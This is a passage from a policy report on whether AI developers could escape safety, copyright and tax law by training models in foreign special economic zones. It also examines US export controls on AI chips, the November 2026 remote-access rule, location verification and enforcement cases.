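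**Tax law** would partly apply. Since 2026, American companies have owed about 12.6 percent on most profits of their foreign subsidiaries, minus a credit for 90 percent of the foreign tax they paid. If a subsidiary in Johor earned $100 million and paid Malaysia's special 5 percent rate, its parent would owe the United States roughly $8 million. The combined tax would be about $13 million, compared with $21 million in federal tax on the same profit at home. The company would save about $8 million, half of what it would save if it paid only the Malaysian tax.

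The developer's home **planning and energy laws** would not apply to the new site. A Californian zoning board or electricity regulator has no say over a building in Malaysia, so the company would need to satisfy only Malaysian officials and the local utility.

| Law | In force | What brings the company under it | Would training in Johor avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Placing the model on the EU market | No |
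| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Training a frontier model, with a clear connection to California | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developing, deploying or operating the model partly in New York | No |
| US corporate tax | Now | Being an American company | Partly |
| US planning and environmental law | Now | Building in the United States | Yes, but Malaysian law applies instead |
| US energy law | Now | Connecting to an American grid or building an American power plant | Yes, but Malaysian law applies instead |

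The company might try to escape the two state laws by having a Malaysian subsidiary do the training. Both laws add up the revenue of affiliated companies, so the subsidiary would still count as a large developer. The subsidiary could argue that California has no authority over a Malaysian company with no staff in the state, and the parent could argue that it had never trained anything. But the definition of a developer also covers whoever "initiated the training", and a court could decide that this means the parent that planned and paid for it.

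### A company that sells nothing

Rules based on market access have much less force if the company never offers the model to anyone else. A trading firm could use its model only to buy and sell shares, and an AI company could use one to develop the next. Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. It is already a normal stage before release. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public. Pistillo is most concerned about companies that use unreleased models to automate AI research, since each model could help build a more capable one with few outsiders watching.

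It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment. Recital 97, part of the explanatory text that precedes the binding articles, exempts a company's own model used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

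Pistillo argues that internal use generally does bring a model under the act, unless its sole purpose is scientific research and development. He offers four possible readings of the text, based on:

- a company putting an AI system into service for its own use in the EU;
- a broad interpretation of "placing on the market";
- the presence in the EU of the organization using the system;
- the use of the system's output in the EU.

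Apollo Research acknowledges that some uncertainty remains about general-purpose models, as opposed to the finished systems built around them. Even if Pistillo is right, the act applies under each reading only if there is some connection to Europe, such as a trading firm's Berlin staff logging in to a model in Johor. A firm with no staff, customers or other business in Europe would probably be outside the act.

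If a company used its model to design a drug and sold the drug in France, regulators would have to decide whether the drug counts as the model's output under the EU AI Act. It probably doesn't, because the act's examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.

California and New York law expressly covers internal use, but only a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates, has to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of internal risks. A new company with $10 billion from investors and no product could fall below that threshold. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it could train a frontier model in San Francisco and avoid the main duties without moving any chips to a zone.

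A company above the threshold would have to move the people who direct and use the model as well as the machines, which is much harder than renting a data center abroad. Employees who used the model from a Manhattan office would arguably be operating it in New York, and a headquarters or research team in California would give that state a strong claim to jurisdiction.

If the developer did all that, the current AI laws would hardly apply, although export licences for American chips could still come with conditions. The US government could prosecute the company if its model broke into American computers, because the effects would be in the United States. But prosecution would come only after the harm, whereas safety frameworks and risk assessments are meant to prevent it. Congress could also regulate American citizens and companies that train models abroad, as it already regulates those that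 pay bribes abroad, but no current AI safety law does so.

### Copyright and the place of training

The place of training has so far mattered most in copyright. Copyright is territorial, meaning each country's law generally covers only copying that happens there. Training involves copying enormous amounts of text and images onto a cluster, so the cluster's location can determine whether an author has a claim.

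Google used a similar approach for Google Books. According to Lancieri and colleagues, it scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use, a flexible American defense for some copying without permission. People in Europe could then search the scanned books and see short extracts. American courts accepted the defense, and Lancieri and colleagues argue that Google avoided liability in the EU because it had done the scanning elsewhere. But in 2009 a Paris court applied French law to Google's use of books from the La Martinière publishing group and ordered it to pay €300,000 in damages.

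#### Getty Images v Stability AI

The first big British case about AI training began in 2023, when the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for training on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped the training claim during the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that any of the training had happened in Britain. British copyright law didn't cover copying done abroad, even by a British company.

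Getty kept a second claim, about importing the finished model. British law forbids the import of an "infringing copy", and an article made abroad can count as one if making it in Britain would have broken copyright. If this rule covered AI models, developers would gain little from training elsewhere and bringing the model back.

On November 4, 2025, Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court ruled against Getty on that claim. She accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an "article", but found that Stable Diffusion was not a copy of the photographs because its internal numbers did not store or reproduce them. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over early versions that had generated images with Getty's watermark. In December, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import question.

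A week after the main British ruling, a Munich court held, by contrast, that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, since simple prompts could bring them out almost unchanged. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. On the court's reasoning, a company that puts such a model on a German server makes a copy in Germany, wherever it trained the model. The two courts considered different models and evidence, but a developer that trained abroad to avoid copyright claims would be much better protected under the British ruling.

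#### The EU's rule on training abroad

The EU has tried to close the gap by making copyright compliance a condition of market access. Its AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting the wishes of authors and publishers who have opted out of data mining. Recital 106 extends this to all providers on the EU market, wherever the copying for training took place.

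Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the recital settles the matter. A recital helps courts interpret an act but can't create a duty by itself. A developer might argue that EU copyright law never applied to its copying in Singapore, so a policy of complying with that law required nothing of it there. The Commission may still be able to fine a company that has no adequate policy, but a French novelist would have much more trouble suing over copies made in Singapore.

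For a developer worried about copyright, the choice of country matters more than whether to train in a special economic zone. Singapore and Japan both allow companies to copy works for computational analysis under certain conditions. These rules apply nationwide, so a developer doesn't need a zone to benefit from them. A zone could hardly offer more, because most countries have promised in treaties to protect foreign authors.

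### Bills in Congress

Most American AI proposals of 2026 would restrict what a company builds or sells in the United States. Their effect on training abroad depends on how Congress words them, because American courts presume that a federal law applies only within the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

The simplest example is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 to pause the construction of AI data centers until national safeguards are in place. CoStar News' *Growing opposition to spread of AI data centers reaches Congress* (2026) describes a pause on building in the United States, which would give developers a strong reason to build elsewhere. But the bill would also ban exports of AI chips to China and other countries until protections are in place. A developer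 could still build a data center in Johor but would have trouble getting new American chips for it. Chips already abroad would keep running, and their owners could charge more for them.

States can't add an export ban to a data center moratorium, so a developer could avoid the moratorium by building elsewhere. CoStar News reports that a Georgia bill would stop counties and cities from approving data centers until March 2027, and that a New York bill would halt permits statewide. The obvious response would be to build in another American state, with the same federal law, courts and suppliers.

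Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed in September with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. A ban on developing a kind of model is easier to evade than a ban on selling it, because the developer can work where the ban doesn't apply. To prevent that, Congress would have to forbid American citizens and companies to develop such models anywhere in the world. Even then, the law wouldn't cover a foreign company with foreign staff.

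Other drafts would make moving less attractive by removing state rules. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal from June that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws. In exchange, AI companies would have a legal duty of care and Washington could block unsafe models. Washington could use that power to block the US release of a model trained in any country, but it might not be able to stop the company from using the model internally.

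Federal preemption could free a developer from California's law sooner than moving could. A new data center takes about two years to open, even in the United States or the Emirates, and a company can keep training at home while it lobbies Congress.

### Do strict rules drive developers away?

AI companies have often warned that regulation will drive them or their staff away. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of California's current law, warning that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, replied that leaving would not help because the bill covered any developer doing business in California.

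Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and an analysis by the California State Assembly calls its successor much narrower and "very light-touch". The warnings may therefore have worked as lobbying, whether or not they were accurate. None of them was a threat to train in a zone and keep selling in the regulated market. Doing that would have avoided little of either bill.

More recently, companies have emphasized the race with China. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI described the Chinese Communist Party as determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the conclusion that safety rules should therefore give way, and identifies three assumptions behind it: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation greatly slows companies, and that a faster but less regulated country is safer.

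Abiri rejects all three. He notes that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, so a few months gained by dropping safeguards would not give a lasting advantage. On the cost of regulation, he cites a 2017 review that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. He also argues that weaker oversight would leave every country more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that nobody can control.

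Abiri's best evidence is the point about lasting leads, though it comes from a single period and a narrowing gap can widen again. The environmental comparison is weaker, because a factory can keep producing after it installs a filter, but a developer can't sell a model if a regulator stops the training run. The evidence suggests that ordinary safety duties are affordable, but it can't show how a company would react to a ban. Abiri is also mainly concerned with which country leads, and a company could move its data center without changing that.

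#### The regulatory game

Lancieri and colleagues describe the choice as a game with three steps. First, a government decides whether to regulate an activity within its borders. If it does, companies comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the activity abroad while still hoping to serve customers in the original country. The government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to cover it.

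The game can end with no regulation, with compliance, with companies leaving the market, or with some companies complying while others successfully evade regulation. Companies that expect the government to extend its law in the third step have little reason to spend money on moving in the second.

A simple calculation, which is not in the article, shows how much depends on the strictness of the rule. Let *C* be what the rule costs a developer at home, *M* the cost of moving, and *q* the probability that the government extends the rule to cover the new site. Moving pays only if

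(1 − *q*) × *C* > *M*

The Carnegie study estimated that opening a 100-megawatt American data center a year late costs about $550 million, a rough value for *M*. If safety reports and audits cost the developer $50 million, moving to avoid them loses money even if the government never responds. If the rule would stop a training run worth $5 billion, moving pays unless the probability of a response is above 89 percent.

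A country with light regulation can gain jobs and tax revenue when companies move there to evade stricter rules elsewhere, which gives it a reason to keep its own rules weak. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Argentina's offer to AI companies reflects the same incentive.

The article considers four possible results worldwide. Countries may live with different local rules, agree on common ones, or insist on incompatible ones, or companies may adopt one large market's rules everywhere, which lawyers call the Brussels effect. For example, after the EU required a common charging port, Apple put USB-C on iPhones worldwide. For AI, the article predicts incompatible rules with occasional cooperation, because governments see the technology as too important to leave to foreign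 regulators.

That prediction is unfavorable for a developer hoping to serve the whole world from one lenient zone. If Europe, America and China each insist on their own rules, the developer has to satisfy all three or give up customers. A training site is also a large physical asset, and Lancieri and colleagues point out that such assets make evasion more expensive.

#### Evidence from data center openings

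Little direct evidence exists on how law affects where data centers are built, and the best of it concerns privacy. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) tracked data center openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. During that time, 71 of the countries adopted limits on sending personal data abroad that were at least as strict as the EU's. They compared openings before and after each country adopted its limits with openings in countries that had not yet adopted such limits or never did.

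More data centers opened after countries tightened privacy rules. Across all countries the increase was about 21 percent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. In economies with more consumer-facing industries, which handle a lot of personal data, openings rose by about a third, or 1.3 extra sites a year. Crypto mining sites, which privacy law doesn't affect, showed no change, so general support for data centers is less likely to explain the increase. Neighboring countries did not lose sites, though the test could not detect shifts between continents.

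These laws gave companies a reason to process data locally, so they built where the data had to stay. An AI safety law with a market-access rule creates no such reason, since it applies equally to a model trained at home or abroad. Frontier training also uses mostly text and images that a developer can send anywhere. The study shows that companies respond to laws about where computing may happen, but it can't show whether a safety law would make them leave. Its main estimates also measure the number of sites rather than their capacity, so a small server hall counts as much as a gigawatt campus.

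Companies have withdrawn products over regulation more visibly than they have moved training. Lancieri and colleagues note that Apple and Meta withheld AI models from Europe, citing regulatory uncertainty, and that Google and Meta gave up services in China rather than meet the government's demands. Each company gave up customers, at least for a time. The clearest case of a law causing computing to move is China's ban on bitcoin mining, which left miners there with no legal way to continue.

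## How far do export controls reach chips in a zone?

American export law still applies to chips in a zone, even if the zone exempts the data center from its host state's law. The United States claims authority over where advanced AI chips go, who receives them and, since November 2026, which companies may rent large numbers of them abroad. It can enforce much of this without entering the zone, because clusters need spare parts and newer chips, and American companies design most of the best chips.

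### How American law follows a chip

Suppose a data center company in Johor orders a thousand Nvidia servers. A factory in Taiwan makes the chips and a contractor in Mexico assembles the servers, so the hardware never has to pass through the United States. American law still covers it under the *foreign direct product rule*, which applies to certain foreign-made goods if their makers relied on American technology, software or equipment. Advanced AI chips almost always qualify, because their designers use American software and the factories use American machines.

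The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rule and applies it to much simpler goods too. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes a settlement with Bosch, the German engineering company, which had sent about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and car software to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty.

Whether the Johor company needs a licence depends on the country, the buyer and the purpose. BIS sorts countries into groups and requires licences for exports to the riskier ones. It also requires one for any buyer whose ultimate parent company is in China, so a Shenzhen firm cannot avoid this requirement by registering a subsidiary in a free zone. BIS usually refuses licences for companies on the Entity List, an export blacklist. Even an acceptable buyer in an acceptable country needs a licence if the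 seller knows the chips are for a restricted use.

These duties continue after delivery. The Johor company may need permission to send the servers to another country (a re-export) or to hand them to a neighbor in the same industrial park (an in-country transfer). Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking machines, shipped equipment to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a blacklisted customer in China. In February 2026 it agreed to pay a penalty of $252 million, which was twice the value of the goods and the most the law allowed.

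American export rules apply to American goods wherever they are, including in the United States' own foreign-trade zones, so a free zone's customs status does not exempt American chips from them.

American law also generally bars other companies from repairing, financing, reselling or using a chip if they know it was transferred illegally. BIS has used this power mostly against aircraft. Until September 2025, it kept eight planes of the Belarusian national airline on a list that barred companies from maintaining or repairing them. Losing access to replacements would be a slow but serious problem for a cluster with several chip faults a day.

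The US government can't switch the chips off. A zone that had already received a large cluster could keep using it until the hardware failed or became obsolete, which may be long enough for several training runs. Export controls are therefore most effective before the chips arrive.

### From country tiers to the November 2026 rule

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and extended the licence requirement to many other countries a year later. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to extend controls worldwide through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, which divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips nearly freely, and countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most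 others, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, would have been limited to about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, except where particular companies won special approval. DayOne's data center in Malaysia's Johor state alone now has more than five times that computing capacity.

The diffusion rule would also have required a licence to export the weights (the internal numbers) of an unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including weights that a company produced abroad on American chips. A developer in a zone might therefore have needed American permission to move its own model to another country.

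The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. For the next 18 months, exporters were unsure which parts still applied. BIS formally repealed the rule, including its control on model weights, on November 19, 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the replacement by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

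The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect the same day. It restores the older licence requirements by country group. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which BIS sees a high risk of chips being diverted. In those five countries, companies with American headquarters don't need a licence if the exporter reports the shipment.

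| Host | Is a licence needed because of the country? |
|---|---|
| Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia | Yes, except for American companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates | Not for approved companies and government agencies |
| Philippines, Argentina and Honduras | No |

As the last row shows, a Honduran company in Próspera could buy Nvidia chips without a licence if it had no Chinese parent and planned no prohibited use, while a similar Malaysian company in Johor would need a licence. BIS ranks countries by the risk of diversion and by their relations with the United States, and nobody has tried to ship a large cluster to Honduras. This could change quickly, because the Commerce Secretary can add any country to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

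BIS also plans to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Its possible responses include restricting those countries' exports to the United States, requiring new chip licences, lowering the countries' status under export law and blacklisting the companies involved. A host state that let a zone ignore American rules could therefore lose access to chips for its hospitals and banks as well as for the zone.

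### The remote access gap

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country. The chips stayed in Malaysia or Indonesia, and only instructions and results crossed the border. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

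The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training language models in Southeast Asian data centers, using computing power leased from non-Chinese owners. The practice grew after April 2025, when the US restricted even the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, reportedly trained its models in China on chips it had bought earlier.

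The Wall Street Journal reported that a Shanghai company had access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and in March 2026 it reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 in Malaysia. The Malaysian cluster could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in roughly five weeks.

These projects show that a major developer can train models outside its home country when it has a strong enough reason. The companies went abroad because the chips were there, and China's rules still applied to the AI services they offered at home, so the projects aren't evidence that developers move to escape safety rules. With a licence to import the same chips, the companies would probably have moved much of the work back to China.

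#### The new threshold

The November rule requires a licence to send chips to a data center in any country if it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or roughly one megawatt of equipment.

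The threshold of 760 H100s is very low for frontier training. At 40 percent utilization, that many chips would need 100 days to complete a training run the size of GPT-3.5's and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The planned ByteDance cluster would be about 100 times the threshold.

Morrison Foerster explains how the rule deals with several ways around it:

- Data centers that are networked to share work count as one site.
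- The duty applies to whoever holds the chips, even if that company had no part in the original export.
- A data center that was built for permitted customers needs a licence before it starts providing that much computing to Chinese ones.

Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products or videos, so an operator has to know whether ByteDance is ranking videos or training a language model. The public can comment until January 19, and industry will probably press for changes to the threshold and the definition of linked sites.

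BIS regulates the chips according to how the data center will use them, and the rule doesn't treat renting in itself as an export. The bureau's power is therefore less certain over a site that received its chips years ago than over a new shipment. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of that doubt by giving the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote use of controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate. If it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

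Neither the bill nor the rule is aimed at a developer that leaves California to escape safety law. An American company can rent a million chips in Johor without reaching the threshold, because only computing for companies from the restricted countries counts toward it.

### Abu Dhabi: export terms as a rulebook

The planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi shows how chip export terms can govern a foreign site. G42, an Emirati AI group, is developing it under a May 2025 agreement between the US and the UAE. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) describes a five-gigawatt campus that includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate that cluster.

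At first, each large shipment needed a licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. Similarly, the Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign data centers apply for advance approval instead of separate licences. They had to give officials details of their security and customers, and accept inspections.

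In July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates to a group of favored countries and replaced most of the licences with a list of approved buyers. The press often described this as making AI chips licence-free for the whole country, a reading that Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects. Access to the chips is limited to approved organizations, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains. They fall into a few groups with different terms:

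- **Emirati government agencies** qualify, including the armed forces, but state-owned companies and government contractors don't, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).
- **G42 and its subsidiary Core42** qualify until April 6, 2027, when their approval expires unless BIS renews it, as Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* points out.
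- **American companies** on the list include OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft, Google and xAI, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

A company outside these groups would need its own licence to bring chips to the campus. The list therefore decides who may own the equipment, a decision that a host state's licensing office would normally make. The expiry date also gives the US government a chance to review G42's conduct before the campus is finished. If the approval lapsed, G42 could keep its chips but would need licences for any more.

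The July change traded some control for speed. An official reviewing each shipment can add a condition when something looks wrong, but a company on the approved list can keep importing until BIS changes its status. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the change would improve security and called some of the criticism inaccurate (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Core42 has an obvious interest in that view, and outsiders can't easily check how well Core42 protects the chips.

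Few, if any, of the campus's chips can be running yet. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported on December 8 that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the site was only entering its commissioning phase, when engineers test the equipment. With chips as efficient as those at OpenAI's campus in Texas, 200 megawatts could power a 10^26 FLOP run in about two weeks.

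After Iran named the campus as a target, the Emirates decided to replace the single ten-square-mile site with a dispersed network of smaller, hardened ones (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, September 2026). That should make the computing harder to destroy, but inspectors will have more buildings to visit.

### Checking where a chip is

A licence may specify that a chip stays in Johor, but BIS can't inspect every server rack. Location verification would let BIS check remotely that the chip is still there.

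The best-known method of checking a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. At the speed of light in fiber, each millisecond of the round trip means at most 100 kilometers of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away and can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. Using servers in several cities can narrow the area where the chip could be.

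A location check based on network delay is much too coarse to show whether a chip is inside a particular zone. An average zone is only a kilometer across. Light in a cable travels that distance and back in a hundredth of a millisecond, and ordinary network delays vary by more than that. The check could show that a chip is still near Singapore but might not distinguish Singapore from Johor. For most export rules, it is enough to show that the chip is not in China.

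Location verification works only if the chip's key stays secret and the chip can connect to the internet. An operator could disconnect a cluster and keep training, so regulators would have to treat a lost connection as a warning sign and ask for an inspection. The test also doesn't identify who is using the chip, so a server in Johor would pass even while a customer in Beijing trained a model on it.

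Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind, first for its Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for exported advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Like the remote access bill, the act will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it.

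Nvidia has objected to compulsory "kill switches" and back doors, which it says hackers could exploit. A location check needs neither, since it can run without giving anyone the power to disable the chip. But foreign buyers may not believe this. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in the H20, and a zone's operator might have the same worry.

#### Malaysia's permit rule

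Host states can add their own checks. Since July 14, 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship high-performance AI chips of American origin, or to send them through the country. Companies must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice. The transit requirement matters for free zones because much of their business is transit.

Malaysia's export rule doesn't control who uses a chip that stays in the country, so it would not have stopped ByteDance from renting computing there. Malaysia acted under American pressure and wants to keep attracting data centers. It therefore has reason to cooperate with the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but also reason to avoid inspecting its largest investors too aggressively.

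### Enforcement

Loose supervision attracts counterfeiters to free zones and could also help chip smugglers, but public cases about AI chips mostly concern countries and trading companies, and few mention a particular zone.

In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In December the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, but not Supermicro itself. They allege that the group sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia and that a large share went on to China.

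Such cases show that American courts can reach people far from the data center, but only after the chips have left. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the trade. A single company with 140,000 chips would have enough for a frontier cluster, but smuggled chips probably end up with many buyers.

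BIS has had few people to look for them. The same think tank noted that one export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, an area that includes four of the five countries BIS singled out in November 2026. Congress raised the bureau's budget for fiscal year 2026 by 23 percent, to $235 million, which is less than the $252 million penalty BIS imposed on Applied Materials.

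An officer also needs the host government's cooperation to visit a data center. Under BIS's October 2022 policy, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company being checked on a warning list, and after another 60 days on the Entity List. An uncooperative zone could keep American inspectors out, but its data centers might be unable to buy American chips four months later.

#### The Nvidia hearing

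Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. Senators asked him about smuggling, Nvidia's sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed, and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). American officials reportedly suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence.

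Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was working to strengthen its safeguards (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The Senate committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

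The hearing did not establish who had diverted chips or how many. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are separately seeking records to find out whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed investigation. If officials did mishandle it, hiring more officers would fix only part of the problem.

### Whose aims the controls serve

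Export controls are the strongest power any government has over computing in a foreign zone, but the United States did not design them to make AI development safe. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes their stated purpose as limiting China's access to advanced chips and related AI. The November rule mainly addresses military and intelligence uses, such as weapons development and cyber-espionage by rival states.

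The United States also favored the Emirates for diplomatic and commercial reasons. The Commerce Department cited the country's help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). The July rule also promised favorable review of applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and wanted Lutnick to testify about it.

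A government can also relax the controls when its priorities change. On December 8, 2025, the day the Justice Department announced the Texas case, Trump said that approved customers in China would be able to buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) put this into effect in January by reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The conditions included independent testing of the chip's performance and security in the United States, a cap on sales to China at half the American volume, and checks against unauthorized remote access. They did not require anyone to test the models that Chinese developers train on the chip.

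The exception for American companies in Southeast Asia matters most for a developer moving abroad to avoid AI law. If the San Francisco company from the earlier example built its own cluster in Johor, its supplier would have to report the shipment but would not need a licence. To get the chips, the company wouldn't have to publish a safety plan or allow an inspection of its training run.

BIS could write safety conditions into future licences. The operator of a foreign cluster might have to accept outside testing of its models, keep records of large runs or let inspectors in, and a buyer that wanted the next generation of chips would have a strong reason to agree. BIS was willing to use a training threshold of 10^26 operations in its discarded control on model weights. But its legal authority rests on national security and foreign policy, so it would need to justify the conditions on those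 grounds. Other governments might also suspect that the United States was using safety as a pretext to protect American companies.

### Chinese chips

A zone could avoid depending on American suppliers by buying Chinese chips, but the US government claims some authority over these too. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate export controls, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. The warning might deter a bank or cloud company that does business in the United States, but it has little force against a state-backed developer that buys from China and doesn't need American customers.

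Chinese chips are good enough to train large models. In January 2026, the Beijing developer Z.ai released an image model trained entirely on Huawei hardware, and a Bloomberg report on the company in July described a large cluster of Chinese chips. Huawei sells a system of 384 Ascend chips that needs about 560 kilowatts before cooling. At 40 percent utilization, 96 of these systems could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. They would contain about 37,000 chips and draw 54 megawatts before cooling, compared with 40 megawatts for H100s including cooling. A zone with plentiful power could supply the extra electricity, although training software for Huawei's chips is less mature and real utilization could be lower.

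Supply is the bigger obstacle. A senior Commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. Production has probably grown since, but so has Chinese demand. American restrictions on chipmaking equipment slow the growth in production, and the November rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. A zone would therefore need Beijing to let scarce chips leave the country, and Beijing could set its own conditions for their use.

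Malaysia briefly considered this route. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei's chips, then withdrew the statement within a day. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. The plan was for 3,000 chips, less than a tenth of what a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need.

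## How else could governments oversee computing in an uncooperative zone?

Export controls are most effective before chips arrive, and the United States designed them to slow China down rather than to check how anyone trains a model. Governments can also oversee AI development through the data centers and cloud services it needs, an approach that researchers call compute governance. They can require cloud companies to check their customers, keep registers of chips, monitor sites by satellite, send inspectors or sign treaties. If the host state refuses to help, most of these tools work only when the company running the data center has something to lose abroad.

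### Why governments focus on computing

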